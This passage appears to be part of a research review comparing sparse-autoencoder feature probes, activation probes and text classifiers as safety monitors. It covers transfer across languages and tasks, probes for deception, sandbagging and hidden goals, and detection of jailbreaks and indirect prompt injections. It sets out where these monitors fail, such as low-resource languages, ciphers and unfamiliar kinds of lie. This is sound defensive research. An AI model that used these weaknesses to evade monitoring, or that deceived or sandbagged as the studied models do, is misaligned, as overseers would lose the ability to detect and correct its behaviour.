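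This five-week student project tested only one language, Indonesian, which is a fairly easy case because it uses the Latin alphabet and has plenty of text online. Wiryadi used a sparse autoencoder only to examine the probe's errors, so the project doesn't compare the two kinds of probe. However, a drop of 0.01 leaves little room for features to improve the result.

Harder tests produce much larger losses. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) trained activation probes in English on Qwen2.5-7B and tested them across languages. With harmful prompts from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, AUROC was 0.991 in Swahili and 0.977 in Amharic. On XSTest, whose harmless prompts closely resemble harmful ones, AUROC fell to 0.786 in Swahili and 0.561 in Amharic, where the confidence interval included chance (0.5). The average drop was 0.276 in low-resource languages, which have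 little training text, but only 0.017 in high-resource ones.

Some of the superficial differences between AdvBench and Alpaca probably remain after translation, so a probe that scores 0.98 on translated AdvBench prompts may still confuse harmless and harmful requests on the same subject. Bricken and colleagues' test was harder in this respect because its harmless prompts included questions about disease.

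Prompts that mix several languages can be harder still. Li and colleagues tested English-trained probes on such prompts and then retrained the probes with multilingual data. Retraining improved results for 19 of the 40 combinations of model family and language and worsened them for the other 21. Afterwards, AUROC ranged from 0.355 to 0.557, so none of the probes was much better than guessing. The score for Llama-3.1-70B barely changed, from 0.489 to 0.494.

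Each language had only 100 prompts, so the per-language scores are noisy. The labels came from Llama Guard 3, a text classifier that itself makes mistakes on mixed-language prompts, so a low AUROC could partly reflect labeling errors. Still, adding languages to the training data evidently doesn't guarantee that a probe will work across languages.

### Do languages share safety features?

If a model represents harm with the same features in every language, a probe trained in English should work in all of them. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B. They translated questions about the misuse of technology from English into Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi. For each language and layer, they found the five features that best predicted a harmful response and the five that best predicted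 a harmless one.

They compared these sets of features by Jaccard overlap, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets of five that share three features have an overlap of 3/7, or 0.43. They also compared the features' directions. For each feature in one set, they took its highest cosine similarity with any feature in the other set, then averaged these values. Two languages can score zero on the first measure and still score well on the second if their features differ but point in nearly the same directions.

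The features predicted responses best in late layers in all three models, with a few exceptions in Llama. But in Llama and Gemma, languages shared the most features in the middle layers. In Gemma's middle layers, for instance, German and Chinese had an overlap of 0.43 for features that predict harmless responses. In Llama's late layers, no two languages had an overlap above 0.081 for features that predict harmful responses, which means they shared fewer than one feature in five.

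In Qwen2.5, by contrast, sharing was highest in the late layers. Arabic and Russian had an overlap of 0.515 there for harmful responses, and they formed a cluster with Indonesian, Vietnamese and Chinese that did not include English. In all three models, English shared less with other languages in late layers than any other language did, with overlaps of at most 0.033 in Llama, 0.042 in Gemma and 0.125 in Qwen. This is a problem for monitors because developers usually have the most labelled data in English.

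Upadhyaya and Sikdar also measured how closely the features for harmful responses align with features that identify the language of the prompt. In late layers, the average similarity was about 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen, but only 0.08 to 0.13 for most languages in Gemma. They then switched off five features for harmful responses while the models answered questions in Hindi. Harmful responses fell from 27% to 8% in Llama, from 51% to 20% in Qwen and from 11% to 8% in Gemma. Llama and Qwen also wrote less of their answers in Hindi, while Gemma still answered mostly in Hindi. So in Llama and Qwen, some features that affect safety also affect the choice of language. A probe that relies on them could give different scores to the same request in two languages.

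Differences between the dictionaries may partly explain the differences between models. The researchers trained their own dictionaries for Llama and Qwen on a mixture that included chat data. For Gemma, they used public dictionaries made from the base model. These had far fewer features than the Qwen dictionary. Five features per language is also a very small sample of the features a classifier might use.

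A more basic problem is that the labels describe the model's response rather than the user's request. If a model answers a question in Hindi but refuses it in English, the two versions get different labels, so the features could differ even if the model recognises harm the same way in both languages. Features that predict compliance can also detect attacks poorly, as Yeo and colleagues' refusal features did.

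### Choosing a layer

These patterns suggest that the best layer for English may be the wrong one for other languages. In Llama and Gemma, a monitor trained mainly on English should transfer better from a middle layer, even if a late layer gives a slightly higher score in English. In Qwen2.5, a late layer might work for a monitor trained in Arabic or Chinese, but it is a poor choice for one trained only in English because English is isolated there.

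The hard-negatives study used that same Qwen model and chose layers by their English scores, which gave layer 13 of 28 for the easy test and layer 23 for the hard one. Some of the collapse in Swahili and Amharic may therefore come from the later layer rather than the harder prompts. Testing both sets of prompts at both layers would separate the two causes.

Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, chose a layer by how well it aligns different languages. For each layer of Llama-3.3-70B, they computed

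U-Score = average similarity of translations − average similarity of unrelated sentences

Both terms compare English sentences with sentences in another language. A high score means that a sentence and its translation produce similar activations because they share a meaning. For ordinary languages, the score peaked at layer 57 of 81. It was much lower for ciphers such as base64 and shifted alphabets, so the model seems to align ciphers with English less well.

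They then trained a small neural network on the layer-57 activations, averaged over the tokens, using 2,800 examples and translations into about half of 73 languages and ciphers. On four tests of toxicity detection, it was 73.4% accurate on average, compared with 64.4% at layer 10, 68.3% at layer 75 and 59.1% at the last layer. Comparing only four layers doesn't prove that layer 57 is the best, but it shows that using the last layer by default can reduce accuracy substantially.

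The same approach could help a feature probe. *Qwen-Scope* also found that languages shared the most toxicity features in the middle layers, but its models were from the Qwen family, where Upadhyaya and Sikdar found the most sharing in the late layers. The two studies used different model versions, tasks and dictionaries, so neither gives a rule for all Qwen models. An operator can instead translate some labelled validation prompts and choose the layer that performs best across all the languages that matter.

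### How text classifiers fare in other languages

Text classifiers trained mostly in English can fail badly elsewhere, but multilingual training removes most of the loss in widely used languages. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports these F1 scores, in percent, for harmful prompts in 17 languages:

| Text classifier | English | Japanese | Arabic | All languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 88.8 | 72.2 | 52.8 | 74.7 |
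| PolyGuard | 88.9 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict) | 89.8 | 85.7 | 85.9 | 86.6 |

WildGuard's training data was in English, while PolyGuard's had 1.9 million examples in 17 languages. PolyGuard's developers also created the test, which probably helps PolyGuard, but Qwen3Guard does equally well without that advantage.

Newer and larger classifiers aren't always better. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports results for detecting harmful responses rather than harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3, which has eight billion parameters, scored 69.7 in English and 62.6 in Arabic. Its successor, Llama Guard 4, has twelve billion parameters and scored 66.4 in English and 46.8 in Arabic.

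Rarer languages and ciphers are harder. Verma and colleagues compared their activation-based classifier with several text classifiers and report these accuracies:

| Classifier | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 81.4% | 43.5% | 16.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 82.2% | 75.8% | 24.7% |
| PolyGuard | 94.5% | 79.2% | 21.3% |
| AegisGuard (defensive) | 88.1% | 76.3% | 83.2% |
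| Verma and colleagues' classifier | 88.3% | 85.6% | 73.1% |

Many of the benchmarks behind these averages contain only harmful prompts, so a classifier could score well by flagging everything it can't parse. That may explain why AegisGuard, in a cautious setting, beats Verma and colleagues' activation-based classifier on ciphers. Two of the seven translated benchmarks also include harmless text, and PolyGuard was slightly more accurate than the activation-based classifier on both, at 78.3% against 76.7% on one and 76.5% against 75.1% on the other. The activation-based classifier was also trained on some of the ciphers. Its results still show that raw activations, without features, can support detection in encoded text when the training data include similar encodings.

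A text classifier doesn't need training data in every language. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) grouped 100 languages by how similarly a multilingual model represents them, and trained a classifier on 13 languages spread across the groups. In 11 low-resource languages it wasn't trained on, the larger version's average F1 ranged from 82.6 to 86.3, compared with 86.3 in English. For Sindhi, training on Hindi alone worked about as well (86.1) as training on Sindhi itself (85.6). Transfer between groups was weaker. On Indian languages, a classifier trained on Chinese scored 82.7, compared with 86.3 for one trained on Hindi.

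A monitor's weakness in a language matters most if the model it protects is also less safe in that language. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models themselves gave unsafe answers in ten languages. Of 61 combinations of model and sampling settings, 22 were least safe in English, including all 16 that used Grok models. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. So an operator can't assume that a model needs the most protection in rare languages.

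Almost all of these tests use prompts translated from English, which leave out much of what people in other countries write. Bansal and Mishra also tested their classifiers on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a dataset with safety labels that reflect local norms. The larger version, which had scored at least 82.6 in every translated low-resource language, scored only 56.8. The smaller version scored 69.4, and Llama Guard scored 26.9.

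## Do features carry over to new subjects and tasks?

Translating a prompt doesn't change its subject, but monitors must also handle subjects and tasks that their training data never covered. For example, a developer may have to train a lie detector on one kind of lie and use it on another. A feature probe could help by scoring higher on average across new tasks, varying less when trained on different samples of the same data, or failing less badly on its worst task. None of these guarantees the others. For example, a probe can give similar results across training samples and still be wrong.

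In the largest comparison, from February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues found that features did no better than activations on average across 113 classification tasks, and did worse when the test data shifted. There is some evidence that features make a probe steadier. In tests of lie detection, the choice of training data has mattered much more than the choice between features and activations.

### Are features a useful extra option?

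The 113 tasks include recognising Python code, spotting front-page headlines and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Only a few, such as detecting toxic or hateful text, resemble safety monitoring. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their main tests on Gemma 2 9B, with every probe applied to layer 20 at the last token.

They call their method the "quiver of arrows". In it, a hypothetical practitioner tries several classifiers on each task and keeps the one with the best AUROC on validation data. The five options for raw activations are logistic regression, logistic regression on a compressed version of the activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The team then added feature probes to the options and measured whether the chosen classifier did better on test data. This test is easier to pass than beating activation probes on average, because features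 would be useful even if they were best on only ten tasks in a hundred, as long as the practitioner could identify those ten from the validation data.

With up to 1,024 training examples per task, the procedure picked a feature probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUROC fell slightly. Adding candidates can lower test AUROC because each one is another chance to pick a worse probe that got a lucky validation score. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, the team says it couldn't reliably tell which method was better, so its correct picks were probably luck.

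A better inductive bias can help little when data are plentiful and balanced, so the team also made the training data worse. It cut the number of examples to as few as two, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the labels. Wrong labels also spoil the validation data, so for that test the team compared one activation probe directly with one 128-feature probe. Features did not meaningfully improve average results in any of these conditions, and the results on Llama-3.1-8B were similar. The procedure often chose feature probes when there were very few examples, but several methods then had perfect validation scores, and the team broke ties in favour of features.

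In one case of label noise, a single feature did better than the activation probe on mislabelled examples. CoLA is a public collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, and some of its labels look wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues had three large language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from the original label on 25% of them. The team trained classifiers on the original labels and tested them against the majority vote. A single feature that responds to ungrammatical text was about as accurate overall as the activation probe. It did much better on the mislabelled sentences, so it must have done somewhat worse on the others. A one-feature probe has only a weight and a constant to fit, which is too little to learn either the labellers' mistakes or their finer distinctions.

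A participant in the discussion of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* objected to using one layer for every task, since the model might represent a concept with a few features at one layer and many at another. Using the wrong layer would then hurt a probe limited to a few features far more than an activation probe, which can combine thousands of directions. The objection has some merit, because the team chose layer 20 as the best layer for activation probes. Selecting the layer separately for each method on validation data would answer the objection.

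### Training with a handful of bad examples

A monitor for rare misbehaviour may have to be trained on thousands of harmless examples and only a few harmful ones. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) studied this situation with probes for spam and dishonesty, including probes on 1,024 features. With one to ten positive examples, training on all the available negative examples instead of a balanced set raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam emails and 0.055 on dishonest answers.

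The email probes lost most of this gain on spam text messages. AUROC rose by only 0.012, and recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by about three percentage points. With 50 to 150 positive examples, both measures fell. So the many negative examples helped the probes learn what ordinary emails look like, which is of limited use on text messages.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked a language model to write more spam, using the few real examples as a guide. Doubling the number of positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. When they multiplied the examples by 10 or 20, feature probes kept improving on emails, linear activation probes levelled off, and probes that compare a text with each class's average got much worse. Some of the generated emails were nearly identical, and a class average moves towards whatever the generator repeats. Feature probes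 may resist this better because their directions don't come from the labelled examples. On text messages, the larger amounts of generated spam gave no consistent benefit.

### Eight shifts, none of them about safety

To test distribution shift, Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on eight of their tasks and tested each on 300 altered examples:

| Task | What changed in the test |
|---|---|
| Grammar; logical entailment (two tasks) | Harder examples from a public benchmark |
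| Does the text contain "living room", "social security" or "control group"? (three tasks) | Another language |
| Was a historical figure male, American or a politician? (three tasks) | Altered names, or cartoon characters instead of historical figures |

The activation probe generally did better than the feature probe. This is weak evidence about how a monitor would handle a new subject, because none of the eight tasks concerns safety and three of the shifts are translations. The feature probe may also have been at a slight disadvantage. The team used a dictionary with an average of 114 active features because descriptions of those features were available, although it had found in its own tests that dictionaries with more active features make better probes.

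The "living room" task shows how a feature probe can fail. One feature detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on French texts. The team had the phrase translated into 15 languages and found that the feature responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one. This suggests the feature was closer to one for two English words than one for a kind of room. The other seven features that best separated the English examples scored between 0.45 and 0.65 on the French texts, so the probe had no reliable feature to use instead. Removing features that looked irrelevant recovered only a little of the probes' lost performance.

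This seems to contradict Anthropic's bioweapons result, where features helped with translated prompts. But a classifier for dangerous biology can draw on many features related to disease and laboratory work, while the "living room" task depends on one phrase. Anthropic's probe also used a specially trained dictionary and maximum pooling.

In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing tested shifts closer to those a monitor would face in use. They trained probes on a ChatGPT-4o model to detect harassment and violence, and tested shifts from English to other languages and between single messages and conversations with several turns. Feature probes generalised worse than ordinary last-token activation probes in two of the four comparisons, mainly because of the language shift. The methods performed more alike when the conversation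 format changed.

Tillman and Mossing compared probes by how well they did on unfamiliar data for a given score on familiar data. Pooled feature probes often scored higher on familiar data, so they could look worse by this standard and still catch more harassment in total, which is what an operator choosing between two finished monitors would care about.

### Can the question be answered?

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for a more abstract concept, whether a model can answer a question from the information it has been given. They trained probes on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of passages paired with questions, not all of which can be answered from the passage. They then tested the probes on four other datasets: questions much like SQuAD's, yes-or-no questions, short equations in which a variable may be undefined, and questions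 about the age of an actor who is either famous or invented.

The team built the feature probes by searching a dictionary of 131,072 features for Gemma 2 and keeping the individual features that best predicted the label. The main results used each feature's value before the autoencoder applies its cutoff, so both kinds of probe were linear. They differed only in whether their direction came from the SQuAD labels or from the dictionary.

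On SQuAD itself, the best features were about 80% accurate and the activation probe about 90%. On the new datasets, neither was consistently better, and features showed no clear advantage on average. At the later of the two layers tested, several features and the activation probe all did well on the equations, and a few features matched the activation probe on the SQuAD-like questions. Some features also did fairly well on the celebrity questions, where the activation probe did badly, but the features did badly on the yes-or-no questions. At the earlier layer, both generally did worse.

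The celebrity questions may not be a fair test. A typical example gives a short article that mentions an actor but not their age, then asks whether the model knows the age. The article never contains the answer, whether the actor is real or invented, so the label depends on what the model already knows. A probe that had correctly learned to detect whether a passage contains the answer should fail this test.

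The team also trained the activation probe on ten random samples of SQuAD. The probes pointed in very similar directions, but their accuracy on the other datasets varied widely. A two-dimensional example shows how both can be true. Suppose answerable questions in the training data have activations at (1, 0) and unanswerable ones at (−1, 0), with a little random noise in the second dimension. Because of that noise, three samples might give probes with weights (1, 0.1), (1, 0) and (1, −0.1). All three classify the training data perfectly, and the cosine similarity between neighbouring probes is above 0.99.

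Suppose a new dataset has a different format that adds 20 to the second dimension of every activation. The probe with weights (1, 0.1) now scores every question 2 higher and classifies them all as answerable, while the probe with weights (1, −0.1) scores every question 2 lower and classifies none as answerable. Only the probe with weights (1, 0) still classifies every question correctly. The training data barely varied in the second dimension, so training did little to favor one small weight over another.

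A single feature mostly avoids this problem because its direction is fixed before anyone collects labels. Training sets only a scale and a constant, so a new sample can move the threshold but can't change how the feature ranks the questions unless it reverses the sign of the scale. The search could still pick a different feature on a new sample, though. The ten repeated runs measured how much the activation probe varies, while the argument that the features are steady relies mainly on how a sparse autoencoder works.

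Steadiness is also less useful if the chosen feature is wrong for the new data. When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found features for each that were more than 80% accurate. But the search on SQuAD had not found the features that worked well for the yes-or-no questions, equations and celebrities. Combining up to five features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the new datasets. When the team searched on the yes-or-no data instead, both kinds of probe transferred considerably worse, perhaps because those data contain only one type of unanswerable question.

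An operator with labelled examples of the new data could use them to find a better feature, but could also use them to retrain the activation probe. It is harder to recognise a feature that will transfer before seeing the new data.

### Lies of a different kind

Deception poses this problem in a severe form. A developer can easily instruct a model to lie and record the result, but the lies that matter most are ones the model tells for reasons of its own. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained both kinds of probe on 1,000 examples that included invented facts, omissions and exaggerations. They then tested them on four kinds of lie from an existing benchmark:

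- In the convincing game, the model tries to persuade the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human.
- In the gender secret, developers have trained the model to know the user's gender and hide that it knows.
- In the harmful choice, the model picks a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question about biological or cyber weapons.
- In the knowledge denial, the model says it doesn't know how to do something dangerous when it does.

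Both kinds of probe read the same layer of Gemma 2 27B. The table gives AUROCs for logistic regression. The last two columns are for probes trained on half of each test dataset, which show roughly how well a probe can do when the lies are familiar:

| Type of lie | Activation probe | Feature probe | Activations, familiar lies | Features, familiar lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
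| Gender secret | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Harmful choice | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Knowledge denial | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Both probes transferred poorly, with the activation probe averaging 0.50 and the feature probe 0.48. The feature probe's worst result was also slightly lower than the activation probe's. Moustafa and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so these numbers can't show which probe was steadier, and gaps of 0.05 could easily be chance.

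The probes trained on familiar lies did far better, and features were almost as good as activations there. So the features had kept most of the useful information, and the main problem was what the probes learned from the training examples. (The comparison isn't exact, because the probes trained on familiar lies read a follow-up question that asks the model whether it was deceptive.)

An AUROC of 0.35 means that the probe usually ranks honest answers as more deceptive than lies. On another model, Mistral Small 3.1, the same kind of activation probe scored only 0.13 or 0.14 on knowledge denials, depending on the layer. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents these denials in the opposite way to a direct fabrication. A simpler possible explanation is that the probe learned to treat cautious replies as honest, since a model that denies knowing how to make a weapon sounds much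 like one that honestly declines to help. In either case, flipping the probe's sign would fix its scores on this test but ruin its performance on the convincing game.

The choice of layer had a larger effect than the choice of representation. On Mistral, moving the activation probe from about a fifth of the way through the model to about two thirds raised its AUROC on the convincing game from 0.76 to 0.84 but lowered it on harmful choices from 0.64 to 0.31. On Gemma, switching from activations to features changed no result in the table by more than 0.05.

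### When deception probes do transfer

Other researchers have had much better results with activation probes. *Among Us* (2025) had language models play a game in which some players must hide that they are impostors. Probes trained on a dataset of prompts instructing the model to pretend to be dishonest had AUROCs above 0.95 in the game, even when applied only to the deceptive statement and not the reasoning before it.

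*Among Us* also found two features that detect deception well, although neither could be used to steer the model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) gives a possible reason. It decomposed a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B into features and found that only 2 of the 16 that mattered most to the probe were among the 16 that most affected the model's own answer. The value of the two *Among Us* features to a monitor depends on whether someone could have picked them before seeing any games, which Heindrich and colleagues found difficult with answerability.

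Varied training data seem to help a great deal. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, including quizzes, deception games and agents that misreport what their tools returned. Half contain a statement that the model should know is false. They trained activation probes on growing portions of the data, with equal numbers of conversations from each source, and tested them on agents that secretly pursue a side task. On all three models shown, detection improved with more data, and the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987.

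Part of that success may come from using the difference between two probe scores. After each step the agent takes, the monitor adds a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" It then uses the probe to score the answers "No" and "Yes" separately, and subtracts one score from the other. If a long coding session adds 2 to both scores, the difference stays the same. Subtracting therefore removes much of the drift between contexts that can make a fixed threshold unreliable.

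In the hardest test, two models deny having a particular hidden goal in conversations with the same structure, but only one is lying. A probe that reads many tokens and layers distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.995. Earlier researchers had found probes ineffective in the same kind of test. Hollinsworth and colleagues changed both the training data and the probe's design, so the improvement may not come from the data alone.

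They didn't test feature probes, so their results leave open whether features would have helped further. But the results do show that poor transfer from one training source, such as Moustafa and colleagues' mixture, is not a fixed limit of raw activations. Features would be most valuable where a developer can't collect such varied data.

### Choosing which directions a probe may use

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to improve transfer from a single source. They trained activation probes on Llama-3.1-8B with 231 answers from roleplay scenarios that gave the model a chance to lie, then tested them in three other settings. In two, the model acts as a trader who has used insider information. It reports on the trade in one and answers a direct question about it in the other. In the third, the model sandbags, meaning it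 deliberately does badly on a task.

An ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.874 on the direct question, 0.706 on the trading reports and 0.606 on sandbagging. To test whether it relied on the wrong directions, Yoo and Skapars used principal components, which are perpendicular directions in activation space, ordered by how much the training activations vary along them. They kept the first 100 and looked for a small subset that would transfer better.

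They began with a search that uses labels from the test setting. Starting with no components, it adds whichever one most improves the score there, and stops when none helps. The labels guide only the choice of components, while the probe's weights still come from the roleplay data. The search kept between 8 and 15 components on average. Yoo and Skapars then had a language model choose components without any test data. It read the roleplay answers that scored highest and lowest on each component, described the contrast, and rated from 1 to 10 how likely it was to help detect deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, and they kept the 19 that received a 6 in both of two runs. These are the AUROCs on the two harder tests:

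| Probe | Trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on roleplay, all directions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on roleplay, 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on roleplay, components chosen with test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test setting, all 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

When restricted to the right components, a probe trained only on roleplay did almost as well as one trained on the new setting. Restricting a probe can therefore improve its transfer a lot, because the probe can't put weight on a shortcut whose direction isn't available. Removing the code direction from a classifier with perfect features would have had the same effect in the earlier example with harmful requests, roleplay and code.

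The 19 components also raised the score on the direct question, so average transfer improved. The worst case improved much less, from 0.606 to 0.662. The experiment used only one training dataset, so it can't show whether the chosen components would make the probe more consistent across training samples.

Most of the components that transferred were not ones the ordinary probe relied on. The ordinary probe gave a lot of weight to components that largely reflect the wording of an answer, such as an explicit "No". One component that helped in both of the harder tests contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details, and the language model gave it a 6. Another that helped in both tests appeared to contrast talk of medical leave with talk of projects, and the model gave it only a 3. Either its description missed something important or the search picked it by luck.

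Yoo and Skapars compared the 19 components chosen by the language model with the first 19 components, and the language model's choices did much better on both hard tests. However, the first 19 include 11 of the 15 components with the most weight in the ordinary probe, so any selection that left out most of them might have transferred better. A further control, using 19 components drawn at random from the 100, would show how much of the gain came from the language model's choices.

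Unlike features, principal components can't outnumber the layer's dimensions, and a single component often mixes several concepts, which may be why none scored above 6. A sparse autoencoder's features might be easier to judge from their descriptions, although the "living room" feature failed in French despite its clear and accurate description. A language model would therefore need examples of how a feature behaves on varied text to judge whether it is reliable enough for a monitor.

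## How do monitors that read activations compare with text classifiers?

Most of the studies so far compared feature probes with activation probes, but an operator can also use a text classifier. In 2025, Goodfire tested all three under one distribution shift for the Japanese company Rakuten. Its feature probe found more of the personal data in real messages than its activation probes, but a small text classifier matched or beat the feature probe. In detecting attacks, text classifiers do better in some categories and activation probes in others, and which does better can change when the operator allows fewer false alarms.

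### Finding personal data in real messages

Rakuten wanted to filter names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses out of messages before processing them further. Goodfire ran each message through Llama-3.1-8B, which served only as a sidecar, running alongside the model that answers the user. Goodfire converted the layer 12 activations at every token into features, using a dictionary of 32,768 entries trained on English and Japanese web text. A classifier then assigned each token to one of the four kinds of personal data or to none.

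The activation probes used the same sidecar without the dictionary. Goodfire also trained two attention probes, one on activations and one on features. Its text classifier was DeBERTa, a language model much smaller than Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on the same task.

All these monitors were trained on synthetic messages. Goodfire tested them on new synthetic messages, on a mixture that included synthetic messages made to look more like Rakuten's, and on real messages. The feature probe lost much less recall than the activation probes when moving from synthetic to real messages. The attention probes did better on this shift than the other activation probes but worse than the feature probe.

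DeBERTa tied with the feature probe on exact matches and beat it on partial ones. For an exact match, a monitor has to mark precisely the tokens that make up an item of personal data, such as an address. For a partial match, it has to mark at least half of those tokens as personal data of any kind. DeBERTa's lead on partial matches therefore means that it left fewer items mostly unmarked, which matters for a filter meant to prevent leaks.

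The two kinds of probe also used different classifiers. Goodfire tried logistic regression and two decision-tree methods, random forests and XGBoost, and kept the best one for each kind of input, which was a random forest for features and XGBoost for activations. To make the comparison more even, it also reported an activation probe with a random forest, and the feature probe outperformed that one too.

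Comparing features and raw activations with the same type of classifier may still favour features if the classifier is a decision tree, because each split uses only one input. Suppose a concept's direction has length 1 and is spread evenly over 100 coordinates, so that the concept at strength 1 raises each coordinate by 0.1. If each coordinate also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a single coordinate separates tokens with the concept from tokens without it by one standard deviation, while a linear probe that sums the coordinates separates them by ten. The encoder already computes such a sum for each feature, so a tree can use it in one split, while a tree on raw activations has to approximate it with many.

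This could also explain why the attention probes, which do add up coordinates, held up better than the other activation probes. Goodfire does not name logistic regression on activations, the usual activation probe in other studies, among the probes in its test on real messages. Features alone don't explain the result either, because the attention probe on features also did worse than the random forest on features.

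### Why did features do better here?

The result surprised Goodfire, since most earlier work had found that features transfer worse. It suggests four possible reasons:

- The shift from synthetic to real messages may be larger than the shifts in earlier studies.
- The dictionary was small, with eight features per dimension of the layer where most earlier studies had 32. A larger dictionary can split one concept into many narrow features, and a small training set may not cover them all.
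- The monitor labels single tokens, while earlier studies classified whole prompts.
- Many of the messages are in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support.

The size of the shift can't be the whole explanation, because Fomin's feature probe did worse than his activation probe on the same model when he left out whole datasets. The size of the dictionary fits that contrast, since Fomin's had 32 features per dimension. But Goodfire also used a dictionary with 32 features per dimension in a test with only Japanese text, and features still beat activations there. (That test used familiar data, so it doesn't show what a large dictionary does after a shift.)

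Labelling single tokens also means that neither the feature probe nor the main activation probe has to pool scores over a message. Features therefore can't have benefited here from the uneven pooling that may have helped them in Anthropic's bioweapons test.

The most direct evidence is for an effect of language. On data like the training data, features beat activations in Japanese and in the mixed set, but not in English alone. However, language wasn't the only difference, because the Japanese test also used the chat version of Llama and a different dictionary. Features also generally did better than activations when Goodfire mislabelled between 1% and 50% of the training examples, including in English.

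### What did the probe save?

Goodfire also compared its probe with language models prompted to find the personal data. At comparable accuracy, the probe cost about a tenth as much as GPT-5 Mini and a five-hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.1. Llama-3.1-8B reached an F1 of 51% when prompted, against 96% for the feature probe on the same model.

That gap overstates the value of activations, because the probe was trained on labelled examples and the prompted model was not. DeBERTa, which was also trained on them, matched the probe's exact-match recall using only the text.

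Rakuten runs Llama-3.1-8B only for monitoring, so its probe lacks the usual advantage of reusing activations that a deployed model has already computed. Goodfire accepts that fine-tuning a text classifier is better in some cases, but argues that an operator who already runs a separate monitoring model (a "sidecar") can add probes for other targets with almost no extra computation and without affecting the existing ones.

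Rakuten put the feature probe into use. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in this outcome. The web page for its later monitoring project, *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), links to a product, a price list and a demo request form. Outside researchers can't repeat the main test because Rakuten's messages are private. To its credit, Goodfire reported that DeBERTa did better on partial matches.

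### Which attacks does each kind catch?

Fomin compared an activation probe on Llama-3.1-8B with three text classifiers. LlamaGuard 3 is Meta's classifier for harmful conversations. PromptGuard 2, also from Meta, has 86 million parameters and looks for jailbreaks and injected instructions. The third is his prompted Llama-3.1-8B. The probe's scores come from leave-one-dataset-out testing, and Fomin set its threshold separately for each comparison so that both monitors flagged the same share of harmless prompts. The table gives the share of attacks that each one caught:

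| False-positive rate | Monitor | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | PromptGuard 2 | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100.0% |
| 0.4% | Activation probe | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| 3.0% | LlamaGuard 3 | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| 3.0% | Activation probe | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |
| 4.4% | Prompted Llama | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% |
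| 4.4% | Activation probe | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.4% |

At false-positive rates of 3% and 4.4%, the text classifiers caught more of the plainly harmful requests. The probe caught far more indirect injections (instructions hidden in material the model processes). It also caught more jailbreaks, though only slightly more than the prompted Llama.

At 0.4%, the pattern reverses, with the probe catching more harmful requests and PromptGuard 2 catching more than twice as many jailbreaks and nearly twice as many injections. In his summary, Fomin says the probe outperforms all three text classifiers on indirect attacks at matched rates, but by his own figures this isn't true for PromptGuard 2.

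The strictest false-positive rate may be the most relevant for a monitor that acts alone. If 100 of 10,000 prompts are indirect injections, a probe at a 3% false-positive rate catches about 60 of them and flags 297 harmless prompts. At 0.4%, the probe flags about 40 harmless prompts but catches about 20 injections, while PromptGuard 2 catches about 37.

PromptGuard 2 may have scored perfectly on password extraction only because it reacts to the system prompt that all those attacks share. None of the harmless datasets uses that system prompt, so the test can't rule this out.

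The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reading activations, because the monitors were trained on different data. Meta trained LlamaGuard to detect harmful conversations, and it leads on those. Fomin trained his probe on several collections of injections, and when he left one out, the training data still included others. Differences in training data can easily produce gaps this large, as they did between text classifiers for other languages. A text classifier trained on the same datasets as the probe, with the same ones left out, would give a fairer comparison.

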